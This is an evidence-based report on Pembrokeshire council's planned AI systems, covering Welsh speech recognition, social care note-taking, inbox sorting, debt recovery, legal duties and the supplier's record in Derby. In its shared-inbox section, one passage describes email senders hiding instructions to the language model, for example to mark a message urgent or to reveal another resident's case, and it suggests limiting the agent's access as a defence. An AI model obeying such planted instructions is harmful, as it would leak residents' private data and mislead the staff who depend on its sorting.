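| techiaith, bilingual | Read aloud, English (Common Voice) | 15.37% |
| techiaith, verbatim | Spontaneous Welsh (Banc Trawsgrifiadau Bangor) | 28.99% |
| techiaith, small real-time | Spontaneous Welsh (Banc Trawsgrifiadau Bangor) | 40.23% |
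| techiaith, small real-time | Spontaneous Welsh (Lleisiau Arfor) | 55.99% |
| techiaith, small real-time | Read aloud, Welsh (Common Voice 23) | 45.52% |

Common Voice consists of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and FLEURS is a similar collection in about 100 languages. BuzzASR's Welsh model was trained on other recordings from these two collections, so the tests suited it. People ringing about a bin pause, start again and may have a television on in the background. The spontaneous recordings are closer to these calls, and the lowest error rate for them in the table is 29 per cent. Some of those errors may be harmless, since a verbatim transcript includes every "ymm" and each one the software gets wrong counts as an error.

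A service running in Microsoft's data centres can use far larger models, so the small model's results should not be read as a forecast for Pembrokeshire. But the small model does illustrate a problem for council calls. It can produce only the 62,392 words on its list, so a street or surname missing from the list can never appear correctly in the transcript. Welsh place names are also harder to handle because their first letters can change. Tenby is *Dinbych-y-pysgod* in Welsh, but "in Tenby" is *yn Ninbych-y-pysgod*. The system has to match all these forms to one place. In north Pembrokeshire it will also have to handle a local dialect in which *oes*, meaning "there is", becomes *wes*.

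Commercial systems may do considerably better. The speech company ElevenLabs claims Welsh error rates of 3.1 per cent on FLEURS and 5.5 per cent on Common Voice on a page advertising its software, *Free Welsh Speech to Text Transcription*. A table on the same page lists 15.1 per cent on FLEURS for version 1 of the product. The 3.1 per cent figure may be for a newer version, but the page does not explain the difference.

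Searches found no independent test of Microsoft's Welsh speech recognition, which ICS.AI might use because its products run on Azure. The closest comparison is for Irish, another Celtic language with relatively few recordings for training. *BlasBench*, a test of 12 speech systems, found that Microsoft's had an error rate of 22.2 per cent on the Common Voice recordings and 57.5 per cent on the FLEURS recordings. Microsoft's system could do much better in Welsh, but the Irish results show how misleading a single test can be, since the error rate on FLEURS was more than double the rate on Common Voice.

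ICS.AI's best-known accuracy figure comes from Renfrewshire, Scotland, where Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that the company's assistant achieved more than 98 per cent "speech and accent recognition accuracy", even with strong regional accents. The article does not define this accuracy or describe the test. The figure may measure how often the assistant recognised what callers wanted, which is easier than getting every word right. No equivalent figure for Welsh was found.

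### Conversations that mix Welsh and English

Many Welsh speakers use some English words in a Welsh conversation, and may switch to English for a technical term or an address. Linguists call this code-switching. In the Siarad corpus, which contains about 450,000 words of recorded Welsh-English speech, 84 per cent of the words are Welsh, 4 per cent are English, and 13 per cent appear in the dictionaries of both languages, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Bangor Siarad Welsh-English Corpus* (2026).

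On those figures, a fluent Welsh speaker may use an English word every few sentences. Software limited to one language per call will have trouble recognising some of those words. The Commissioner's statement includes a similar criticism of Microsoft Teams, where users must set captions and transcripts to either Welsh or English for each meeting.

No published word error rate for mixed Welsh-English speech was found, so the evidence comes from other languages. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test of speech recognition for businesses, compared mixed speech with speech in a single language. Switching languages significantly increased the word error rate in 39 of 62 comparisons, though some systems still performed reasonably well.

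Whisper, an openly available speech model from OpenAI, was not part of that count and failed in a different way. When the researchers did not tell it which language to expect, it chose one and translated the rest into English instead of transcribing it. This matters for Welsh because the BuzzASR model and several of Bangor's are adaptations of Whisper. The extra training may have removed the fault, but only a test on mixed Welsh-English speech would show whether it did.

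An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one language. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 systems on 2,000 recordings that mix English with Yoruba, a major West African language. Almost all the systems got more than 97 per cent of the Yoruba words wrong, but they recognised the English words far better. Errors were concentrated where speakers switched into Yoruba. Welsh results may be better, because the test was strict in counting Yoruba accent marks and Welsh has had more support from speech researchers. The method would still work well for Pembrokeshire, which could count errors separately for Welsh words, English words and the words just after a switch.

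### Why failures in Welsh could go unnoticed

Because 3 per cent of calls are in Welsh, the overall results will look much the same whether the Welsh service is good or bad. If the assistant resolved 60 per cent of English calls but only 20 per cent of Welsh ones, the combined figure would still be 58.8 per cent.

Routine quality checks have a similar weakness. If staff reviewed one call in every hundred, they would hear about 2,200 English calls a year and 69 Welsh ones. For a resolution rate of around 40 per cent, the rate Renfrewshire reported, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for English and 12 for Welsh. Staff could easily miss a ten-point gap between the languages. The council could bring the Welsh margin down to 3 points by reviewing about 1,000 Welsh calls a year, or one in seven.

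Rare faults would be harder to catch in Welsh because there are fewer calls. A mistake that affects one call in 200 would occur about 1,100 times a year in English and about 35 times in Welsh. Staff might notice the pattern in English within days, but about three cases a month in Welsh could look like unrelated bad calls.

The council also needs a reliable record of which calls were in Welsh. The techiaith bilingual model identified the language correctly in 98.86 per cent of test recordings. A system that mislabelled both languages at that error rate would record about 2,500 English calls a year as Welsh, alongside about 6,800 genuine Welsh calls. More than a quarter of the calls recorded as Welsh would then be in English, which would distort the Welsh results. Asking callers to choose a language at the start would avoid most of these errors, and the present phone service already has separate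 Welsh and English queues.

Complaints will not show how well the assistants serve Welsh speakers. The council received only two about its Welsh services in 2024-25, one about a poor translation and the other about a reply sent in English by mistake. Welsh-speaking callers who struggle with the assistant may switch to English instead of complaining. The statistics would then show a successful English call and one fewer in Welsh, which could look like falling demand for Welsh.

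### What would a fair test measure?

The council could test the assistant before launch by asking bilingual residents to make the same enquiries in both languages. The callers should include people from different parts of the county, older speakers and people still learning Welsh, and some calls should mix the two languages. Because the enquiries match, any large difference in results between the languages would suggest a problem with the assistant, rather than that Welsh speakers ring about more complicated matters.

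Recordings of real calls would add the noise and hesitation that a script lacks. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) used recordings from a Scottish advice charity and a housing association, and found that further training on such recordings improved Whisper's performance. Pembrokeshire receives nearly 7,000 Welsh calls a year, but it would need a lawful basis for using recordings that contain personal information.

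Once the service is live, the council should publish its resolution rate for each language, which is the share of enquiries that end without staff stepping in. Suppliers often call this the deflection rate. It may count callers who give up as resolved, so the council could check it by recording how many people ring again about the same thing within a few days.

To measure the error rate, Welsh-speaking reviewers would listen to a sample of Welsh calls and check each answer against the council's rules, while English-speaking colleagues did the same for English calls. A separate word error rate, which measures mistakes in the transcripts, would help to locate the fault. If the transcripts are good but the answers are wrong, better speech recognition will not help, and the council should look at its Welsh pages or the language model.

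The council also needs to measure waiting times separately for Welsh and English callers. The assistant can presumably answer at once in either language, so the average time to pick up could fall almost to zero while people who need an adviser wait longer than before. It would be more useful to time the wait from when the assistant starts a transfer, or from when the caller first asks for a person. The council's current target is an average wait of no more than two minutes for both queues. Welsh callers now wait 21 seconds less than English callers, an advantage they could lose without the council missing its target.

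The last measure is the share of Welsh-speaking callers who reach a Welsh-speaking adviser when they need a person. In 2024-25 the council recorded 169 employees at level 3 or 4 in its assessment of Welsh skills, less than 3 per cent of its workforce, although some staff may not have completed the assessment. The number at level 1 or above fell from 868 to 765 in a year. The council's *Welsh language Standards Annual Report 2024-25* attributes its continuing difficulty in building Welsh-language capacity to a national shortage of bilingual workers.

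If the assistant handled simple Welsh calls well, Welsh-speaking advisers would have more time for difficult ones. That benefit would disappear if the council cut contact-centre posts to save money and lost Welsh speakers as a result. Welsh callers the assistant could not help would then be more likely to finish the call in English, which standard 11 allows when no Welsh-speaking colleague can deal with the subject.

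## What will AI do in social care, education, inboxes and debt collection, and what checks apply?

Residents do not see most of the other first-phase systems at work. A resident who reports a missed bin by phone can often tell at once if the assistant has misheard, but may never read the record when a social worker uses AI to write up a visit. Staff therefore have to catch the mistakes in those records.

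Searches found no detailed account of how these systems will work in Pembrokeshire. The table shows how such tools normally work and who would usually approve the result.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Usual approver | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social care notes | A recorded conversation | A transcript, summary or draft assessment | The social worker | A false or missing fact affects someone's care |
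| Individual Development Plans | Reports from schools and specialists, and the family's views | A draft plan | A school's learning needs coordinator or a council officer | A child gets the wrong support |
| Shared inboxes | Emails and attachments | A label, a destination and a draft reply | The team that receives the email | An urgent message waits in the wrong queue |
| Council tax debt | Account, payment and contact records | A list of overdue accounts, and messages to debtors | A council tax officer | The council pursues the wrong person, or someone too ill to respond |

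### Social care notes

The social worker records a conversation, and speech recognition turns it into text. A language model then writes a summary, a list of actions or a draft assessment for the social worker to correct. Conversations in Welsh carry the same risk of transcription errors as phone calls.

There appears to be no published test of ICS.AI's note-taking product in social work, so the evidence comes from similar tools. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses Magic Notes, which Pembrokeshire already pays for. Stephen Morgan, the council's director of social work, described the results in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. In a pilot in the adult protection team, staff saved an average of up to nine hours a week. The council then trained 1,100 people, of whom about 300 use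 the tool regularly. Those regular users chose to use it, so they may gain more from it than their colleagues would. The council planned to measure how staff spend their time again after a full year, which should be a better test than the pilot.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

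Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that even the keenest users had found errors. One AI-written record included signs of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed them before the record reached the council's files. Such an error could stay on a person's file for years and influence a court's decision about their children. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or dwelt on the weather and pets when the important point was a child's distress at their parents' arguments.

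Interviews can show that these errors happen, but not how often. None of the social workers thought that errors had got into their own records, yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in the work of colleagues, who presumably trusted their own records too. In *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the British Association of Social Workers highlighted the institute's warning that staff could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in AI-written notes. That puts much of the risk on people who did not choose the software and cannot change it.

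Swindon, in south-west England, has reported bigger savings. Administrative time there fell by 63 per cent, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The time taken to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, a clear gain if the records were as good as before. The assessment conversation fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Social workers may have spent some of the earlier time typing, but a much shorter conversation also gives people less chance to raise something they find hard to talk about. The announcement does not give the number of assessments or any measure of their quality.

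Beam, which makes Magic Notes, paid for its own research into the tool. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reported that users saved time and felt more engaged with the people they supported, but that some corrections took a long time. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI note-taker for two weeks. The social workers said it brought out information they had missed in interviews, although a trial this small cannot establish an error rate.

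Whether staff check the notes also matters to the public. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Each carer saw one of three versions of a care assessment: a social worker took notes by hand, AI wrote a summary that the social worker checked, or AI wrote a summary with no mention of a check. Jed Meers, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that ratings dropped sharply on almost every measure when the version didn't mention a check. Carers rated the checked AI summary higher than handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as an individual.

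Some children associate being recorded with police interviews, and social workers told Ada Lovelace Institute researchers that they would not record people with paranoia. If a council expected staff to use the tool on every visit, social workers would no longer be able to decide when recording is inappropriate.

### What summaries leave out

A summary can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence is accurate. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether these omissions depend on a person's sex. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council and made a second version of each that changed only the person's sex. Four language models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

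Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the sexes, but those by Google's Gemma used about 5 per cent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 per cent more about mental health. One Gemma summary described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record was rewritten to be about a woman, the summary described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

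Councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who read only those two summaries might put the man first. Rickman did not test whether that happens in practice. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses, and found only 18 cases in almost 1.6 million opportunities. Most of the difference therefore came from leaving out women's health problems or describing them more vaguely.

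These results do not show that Pembrokeshire's system will be biased, because Rickman tested small models, the newest from 2024, and ICS.AI has not named the ones it will use. Llama 3 may also have had an advantage, because Rickman used it to tidy and rewrite the records before any model summarised them. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later paper, attributes the contrast between Llama and Gemma to how each company trained its model. If so, the council can avoid the problem by testing models before it chooses one. Rickman's code is public, and the same method would work for testing age bias or, with more care over the wording, disability bias.

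### Individual Development Plans

Under the Additional Learning Needs and Education Tribunal (Wales) Act 2018, the school or council that maintains an Individual Development Plan must secure the extra provision it describes. Families can ask the council to reconsider a school's plan and can appeal to the Education Tribunal for Wales.

The wording of a plan therefore affects what a family can enforce. A parent can easily tell whether a child is getting a promised 45 minutes a week with a speech and language therapist, but almost anything the school does might count as "regular opportunities to develop communication skills". Language models are good at writing vague promises like the second. Given thin notes about an autistic child, a model is likely to fill the gaps with what such plans usually contain, and a busy coordinator may accept the result because it reads well.

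The model could also add to a draft plan support that nobody has agreed to, such as weekly therapy. If the mistake stays in the final plan, someone has to provide that support, which would add to the overspend the council already expects on additional learning needs. A plan that includes details from another child's file would breach data protection law and be a poor guide for the teacher.

The tool could still help families who are waiting. Schools normally have 35 school days to decide whether a child has additional learning needs and issue a plan, and councils have 12 weeks. Staff have to gather reports from teachers, psychologists and therapists, which may overlap or conflict. Software could put the reports into a common format and flag missing information, such as whether the child needs the support in Welsh, which the plan has to specify. This would be safer than using AI to decide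 how much support to offer.

The closest Welsh evidence comes from Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board in south Wales, where staff who assess children for conditions such as autism use AI to write up conversations. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out long-term plan to harness AI for public services* (2025) quoted the service's manager as saying that the tool saved staff hours each week and that families had commented on the reports' accuracy. Families can correct a write-up of what people said more easily than they can correct a plan for what a child should receive. No published test of AI-drafted Individual Development Plans has been found.

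Staff would do better to hear from the family before using the software. Children and parents are expected by law to take part in decisions about the plan, and a polished draft that arrives before the meeting may discourage them from asking for something different.

### Shared inboxes

Council staff often share an email inbox with others in their department. An inbox system assigns each email to a service, estimates how urgent it is and looks for an existing case. An AI agent can then retrieve the relevant record and draft a reply. ICS.AI's platform can hold a draft until a person approves it, but the company has not said which emails in Pembrokeshire will need approval.

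Sorting an email wrongly may do more harm than wording a reply badly. Suppose a resident spends three paragraphs complaining about rubbish and mentions in the fourth that the child next door always seems hungry. If the system gives each email a single label, this one goes to the waste team. A person could make the same mistake, but the software would repeat it in every inbox it sorts. A sender can also hide instructions to the language model in an email, for example to mark the message as urgent or reveal information from another case. Limiting which records the AI agent can open reduces the damage from such an attack.

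ITPro's *How Welsh councils are improving services with Microsoft Copilot* described a simpler system in neighbouring Carmarthenshire, an AI agent that answers customer enquiries using questions and answers from the council's website. The council said the agent had helped it meet its ten-day target for complaints. An agent that uses only public information cannot disclose a resident's private details from the council's files, but it also cannot tell residents what has happened to their cases.

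Residents are also using AI to write to councils. Dimitri Batrouni, the leader of Newport City Council in south-east Wales, told a committee that valid complaints thought to involve AI had recently risen by 90 per cent, and non-valid ones by 77 per cent. Thomas, in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, reported the percentages but not the number of complaints, so the 90 per cent rise could be from ten to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Staff also have to judge whether a resident used AI, which they cannot do reliably from the text alone.

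Rhondda Cynon Taf, a council in the south Wales valleys, reported 20 second-stage complaints about social services in 2025-26, up from four the year before, while first-stage complaints stayed at about the same level. The council partly attributed the rise to AI tools that make complaints easier to write. Independent investigators examine second-stage complaints, so a faster reply from the inbox system would save little of that work.

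Treating these complaints as junk would be a mistake. Lewis's *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* reports that complainants in Rhondda Cynon Taf won all or part of their case in 14 of 19 second-stage outcomes. AI may have helped people with good cases who would otherwise have given up. An inbox system that gave lower priority to messages that read like a chatbot's would penalise these people.

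Batrouni, the Newport leader, thought AI could deal with simple enquiries, giving staff more time for difficult ones. But he also told the council's cabinet that he wanted to avoid using AI to answer enquiries written by AI. A resident could use AI to turn a two-line problem into a two-page letter, which the council's software would summarise, perhaps wrongly, and answer with another page, without getting any closer to fixing the problem. Rhondda Cynon Taf is planning an online form that asks for the details of the complaint and what the person wants done, which would make complaints easier for both people and software to deal with.

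### Council tax debt

ICS.AI describes the debt recovery system in terms of "data unification" and "automated engagement". Data unification normally means bringing together records about the same person or property from different systems. A council may hold someone's tax account in one database and their housing records in another, with the name spelt differently in each. Software compares names, addresses and dates of birth to work out which records belong together.

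The software can join the records of two different people or fail to connect two records of the same person. For example, it could merge the records of a father and son who are both called David Davies and live on the same farm, and the council could then chase the son for the father's bill. If it misses a match, the council may keep writing to someone who has moved away, or may not realise that a debtor has a social worker. Owen reported in *Councils to use AI to collate information they collect on children* that four councils in south-east Wales plan to match records about children in a similar way.

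Pembrokeshire already buys a matching system for social care. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Person Matching Facility for Eclipse Case Management* (2025) describes a five-year contract, worth £66,630 before VAT, to support online referrals. The council would need a lawful basis before its debt system could use social care records in collecting tax, even if the aim was to protect the debtor.

"Automated engagement" probably means software that texts, emails or calls people who fall behind on payments, perhaps with AI handling the replies. There is a good case for contacting people early. A Band D household paying in ten instalments pays roughly £170 a month towards the county council's share of its council tax. If it misses a payment and does not catch up after a reminder, it can lose the right to pay in instalments and owe the rest of the year's bill at once, which could be more than £1,500.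 The council can then ask a magistrates' court for a liability order, which adds costs to the debt and allows the council to take money from wages or benefits, or to send enforcement agents.

A text message in the first week costs almost nothing and might reach someone who has changed banks and forgotten to set up a new payment. The council could also use it to tell people on low incomes about the council tax reduction scheme, or to offer to spread the payments. Many people would rather arrange this by text than talk to an official about money.

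The same message can harm someone who cannot act on it. Someone with dementia may not understand repeated reminders, and someone with severe depression may stop opening anything from the council. The system would record both as failing to respond, just as it would someone who could pay but chose not to. Debtors in England and Wales can also get a legal "breathing space", during which creditors must pause enforcement, so the software has to stop when one begins.

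Bad data can affect the council tax bill itself. Carmarthenshire's cabinet heard about a council that faced legal challenges after AI-generated data identified the wrong properties for council tax reassessment, Nation.Cymru reported. Pembrokeshire could limit the harm by letting software send a first reminder but requiring an officer to check the account before any step towards court.

### What the law requires

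The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on personal data, requires the council to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment covers what data the council will use, whether it needs that data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, before it starts using the data.

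Recording conversations about health, abuse and family life would almost certainly require an assessment, and matching debtors' records probably would too. In its own assessment, Dumfries and Galloway judged that its note-taking tool gathered the same data for the same purposes as before. That may be true of the finished note, but a full recording contains more than a note, including remarks by anyone else in the room. The council has to decide who can listen to the recording and when to delete it.

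The law used to prohibit software alone from making most decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them put their case, contest the outcome and have a person reconsider it.

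The change came from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* says even simple systems can fall under the rules, so a program that automatically put every unpaid account on a list for court might count.

*Automated Decision-Making*, an article by the law firm Wiggin, notes that the law remains stricter for decisions that use health information or other especially sensitive data. The main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and legal authority backed by a substantial public interest. Decisions about social care and additional learning needs nearly always involve health information. Council tax decisions sometimes do, for instance when a severe mental impairment reduces the bill.

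These rules would not normally apply to an AI summary of a care visit, because it is not a decision about how much care to provide. They would apply if a manager set the level of care from a score or recommendation without properly considering the case. Sorting an email usually has no significant effect on anyone, but automatically rejecting an application for help with a bill could significantly affect the applicant.

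The Equality Act 2010 adds a duty to consider how the systems affect different groups, including disabled people, older people, and women and men. Welsh councils must also assess the likely impact of new policies and publish a report if that impact would be substantial. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the Equality Act duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force did not know how the supplier had trained the software. By the same reasoning, Pembrokeshire should not simply accept a supplier's word that its summaries treat men and women equally.

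Welsh Government policy supports AI more than it restricts it. The AI Plan for Wales, published in November 2025, aims to spread AI across public services. Its early measures include an Office for AI to lead that work, an independent advisory group and ethical guidance for public bodies. The plan does not give residents new legal rights.

Other bodies offer more detailed guidance. The TUC says the Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together the Welsh Government, public employers and unions, has published advice on software that helps to manage staff. This advice would be relevant if Pembrokeshire used the inbox system's records to compare how quickly employees work. Social Care Wales' *AI guide for social care in Wales* (2025) covers getting people's informed consent before using AI tools. The UK government's guidance of November 2026 is less directly relevant because the Welsh Government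 is responsible for social care in Wales.

### Can staff check everything?

The usual answer to these risks is to have a person check what the AI produces. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London councils, advises that the check must be timely, meaningful and competent. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of a check that is not meaningful, in which a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score, without weighing up the application.

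Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they checked every line so carefully that they saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes. An hour's conversation, at about 150 words a minute, produces a transcript of 9,000 words, which takes nearly 40 minutes to read. In two minutes a social worker can read the summary but not compare it with the transcript. They were at the visit, so they would probably notice an invented suicide risk, but they are less likely to notice that the summary leaves out a fall, especially if they read it several days later.

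A social worker could not see the kind of bias that Rickman found, because each summary may look reasonable and the difference appears only when someone compares hundreds of matched records. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly argues that bias in summaries is harder to spot than a plain error. Parker also argues that councils should set aside some of the saved time for checking.

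Councils may instead face pressure to use AI to cut posts. Worcestershire County Council is cutting 22 social care posts, and an AI tool could help to replace them, according to *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026). Morgan, by contrast, told the CELCIS webinar that Dumfries and Galloway had never meant its tool to save money, because its social workers were already too busy. Pembrokeshire's contract includes a savings guarantee, so the council will have to decide how much of the time saved staff can keep.

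Checking the other systems' output could also take more time than staff have. Checking 200 draft emails a day at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day for one employee. An officer who approved 300 accounts for court action in an hour would have 12 seconds for each, too little to read the account history, so the ICO could reasonably treat the decisions as fully automated. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

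A care assessment needs closer checking than a reply about library opening hours. Staff could review a sample of such replies after the system sends them. To test the reviewers, managers could put known errors into some practice drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss half the errors, requiring them to read every draft will not protect residents very well.

### What Pembrokeshire has published

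Searches found no AI policy from Pembrokeshire, and no data protection or equality impact assessment for the ICS.AI systems. The council may have written these documents without publishing them. Carmarthenshire's AI policy went to its cabinet in public, so residents there can read the rules and see that staff may face disciplinary action for breaking them.

Searches also found no entry for Pembrokeshire in the UK government's collection of algorithmic transparency records. These standard records explain what a public body's software does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Central government departments must complete them for many of their systems, but they are optional for councils. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that councils should register their note-taking tools, so that courts and the public can tell when AI may have helped to write a record.

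The law does not generally require the council to publish a data protection impact assessment. Anyone can ask for one under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the council could withhold parts, for example to protect the security of its systems.

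## What have the same supplier's systems achieved in Derby?

When ICS.AI announced the Pembrokeshire contract, it cited Derby City Council as proof that its approach works. Derby is a city in the English Midlands with about 264,000 people, and its council has used ICS.AI's phone and web assistants since 2023. Derby's figures consistently show that the assistants handle about half of enquiries without staff. The evidence that AI has saved the council £12 million is much weaker.

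### The first assistants

Darcie answers general council enquiries, and Ali serves tenants of the council's housing company, Derby Homes. Both started on the web in April 2023 and on the phone in May, where they replaced a recorded list of numbered options. According to Computer Weekly's *Derby City Council extends AI project with multi-million deal*, the first version tried to identify the caller's query, then texted a link to an online answer or put the call through to one of 40 departments. Council officers had written that version's answers in advance, so it was much less flexible than the generative system Pembrokeshire is buying.

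Derby's business case assumed a resolution rate of 21 per cent. Andy Brammall, the director in charge of the programme, reported a rate of 43 per cent in Derby City Council's slide presentation *Transforming Using AI Technology*, along with a 40 per cent fall in customer service calls. The resolution rate was double the target, although the target may have been cautious.

The assistants saved about £200,000 a year. BBC News' *Derby City Council to save £200,000 through job losses due to AI* attributed the saving to the loss of four full-time-equivalent agency jobs. But Derby News, a local website that has criticised the assistants, reported in *Council's Darcie/Ali digital talker "deflects" 42% of callers with questionable answers* that the saving also included £100,000 of work that contractors no longer did.

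A freedom of information response cited by BBC News dated the loss of two full-time-equivalent posts to the 2022-23 financial year, which ended on 31 March 2023, before either assistant had taken a call. The council may have cut the posts in anticipation of the assistants, or the year in the response may be wrong.

Either way, £200,000 is a small saving for a 40 per cent fall in calls. One reason, according to Brammall's slides, is that the council used some of the time it gained to deal with complex calls and keep its older contact channels open. That may have helped residents, but it did not reduce the council's spending.

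### The forecast of £12.25 million

Derby then commissioned ICS.AI to look for further uses of AI, as Pembrokeshire later did. *Transforming the Council using AI Technology* (Haynes, 2023) presented the results to Derby's Cabinet on 20 December 2023. After its workshops, ICS.AI proposed developing 54 ideas, which were expected to save at least £12.25 million. The report did not call this an annual figure, but BBC News' *Derby council AI savings plan prompts concern* and Computer Weekly both reported it as the yearly saving once everything was running.

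Adult social care accounted for £8.9 million, or 73 per cent, and customer enquiries for only £1 million. Derby planned to review people's care packages more often, avoid some residential placements, and help people claim benefits that could go towards the cost of their care. It also expected the NHS to pay for more people's care, which would help the council's budget by moving the cost to the NHS.

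Care reviews save money when staff find that someone is receiving more support than they need. Brammall's slides called this "right sizing". It may free money for someone else if the review is accurate, but a poor review takes help away from a person who needs it, and the accounts would show the same saving in either case.

It is also hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI. Derby's draft budget for 2024-25 included £3.925 million of AI savings, of which £2.904 million was to come from care reviews led by "AI and Occupational Therapy". A council could hire more occupational therapists to review care packages without buying any AI. Derby would need to compare teams with and without the software to separate its effect from that of the therapists, and no such comparison has been found.

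Cabinet approved a £7 million contract, while Computer Weekly's *Derby City Council eyes £12.25m annual savings with AI and chatbot deployments* put the programme's cost at £7.4 million. The higher figure matches Haynes's forecast for the whole programme up to March 2028, which includes £1.48 million of spending under other council contracts. Neither figure covers the launch of Darcie and Ali.

For Derby's plan, Haynes proposed a fixed price, with some payments depending on results, and said the second phase would not begin until the first had achieved its outcomes. Pembrokeshire has not said whether its contract has similar terms.

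The work took much longer than Derby expected. Cabinet's 18-month timetable was based on a start in early January 2024, with the new version of Darcie due in the four-month first phase. The phone version went live in May 2025, about a year late. Ali's upgrade, in the second phase, was due by the end of 2024, but in May 2026 the council was still planning it for "the coming months".

### The generative upgrade

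The new Darcie could hold a longer conversation and answer questions about adult social care for the first time. Hickman reported that transferred calls fell by 84 per cent at peak times on the first day.

Derby City Council described the 84 per cent as a fall in peak-time calls to the switchboard since the launch on 20 May. A few months later, Government Technology's *Leading the AI revolution in local government* reported an 85 per cent fall in misdirected calls to the switchboard. Transferred calls, switchboard calls and misdirected calls are different things. For example, if Darcie puts a caller straight through to the right housing officer, the call has been transferred, but it hasn't gone through the switchboard or to the wrong team.

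The 84 per cent fall probably refers to calls that used to reach a switchboard operator, who then had to find the right team. It cannot apply to all the calls that staff answer. Before the upgrade, the assistants resolved about 44 per cent of enquiries, leaving 56 per cent for staff. Darcie then resolved 57 per cent, leaving 43 per cent, so the share reaching staff fell by about 23 per cent (13 ÷ 56). Fewer switchboard calls would be an improvement, but Pembrokeshire should not expect its advisers' calls to fall by close to 84 per cent.

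Darcie's resolution rate has been fairly steady since the upgrade. It was 56 per cent over the first 50,000 calls, and Hardyal Dhindsa, the Cabinet member for digital transformation, gave councillors the same figure in January 2026. In May 2026 Derby City Council reported 54 per cent for Darcie and 44 per cent for Ali. The announcement does not say what period these rates cover, but Darcie's is probably recent, because an average since 2023 would include two years at the older, lower rate.

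Ali still uses the older technology, so it can be roughly compared with Darcie. The gap between the two assistants is ten percentage points, close to the 13-point rise in the reported rate when Derby upgraded Darcie. Some of the gap could exist because tenants asking about repairs may have harder questions than residents asking about bins. But both comparisons suggest that generative AI lets the assistant finish roughly one more enquiry in every eight to ten.

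The council also said the two assistants had handled more than 3.2 million enquiries. ICS.AI's case study, *From AI Pilots to the UK's First Unified AI Operating Model*, reports 3.25 million questions from 1.56 million phone calls and 117,000 web interactions. The council's "enquiries" are almost certainly these questions, which average about two per contact. The total counts a question again each time someone repeats it because the assistant misunderstood.

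### What a resolution rate hides

A high resolution rate does not mean that residents got what they needed, and much depends on what the council counts as resolved.

Derby News quoted the definition of success that Brammall gave a scrutiny committee in December 2023. It covered enquiries that the assistant had fully answered and those where it had sent the caller to "another channel", such as the website. A caller who was texted a link therefore counted as a success, even if they had no internet access or had rung because the web page confused them.

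Derby News also argued that the figures did not separate satisfied callers from those who hung up. If a resident gives up on the assistant and rings again later to ask for an adviser, the council receives two calls, only one of which reaches staff. The resolution rate for those calls is 50 per cent, although the assistant did nothing useful. A count of repeat calls would reveal such cases, but Derby does not appear to have published one.

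Wrong answers can count as resolved too. When Derby News told the first version of Darcie that it wanted to report an abused child, the assistant advised ringing the police but also gave the main number for Derby Homes and a link about vulnerable adults. If a caller had written down that number and hung up, the call could have counted as resolved. Derby News also found that Darcie gave a useful link when asked how to set up a payment plan for council tax, but not when asked about paying over a longer period. Generative AI should cope better with differences in wording, but no independent repeat of these tests on the new version has been found.

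The rate is also a poor measure of staff time saved, because the assistant tends to take the shortest calls. To use invented timings, if the 54 per cent of enquiries that Darcie resolves would each have taken an adviser two minutes, and the other 46 per cent take six minutes each, Darcie saves only 28 per cent of the advisers' time. A council that cut 54 per cent of its advisers on the basis of the resolution rate would soon have long queues.

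The new system should be compared with the old one, because callers also hung up on the recorded menu, and some of them had probably already found what they needed on the website. A 40 per cent fall in calls to advisers is therefore more useful evidence than the resolution rate, although it would also include people who gave up.

### Feedback and complaints

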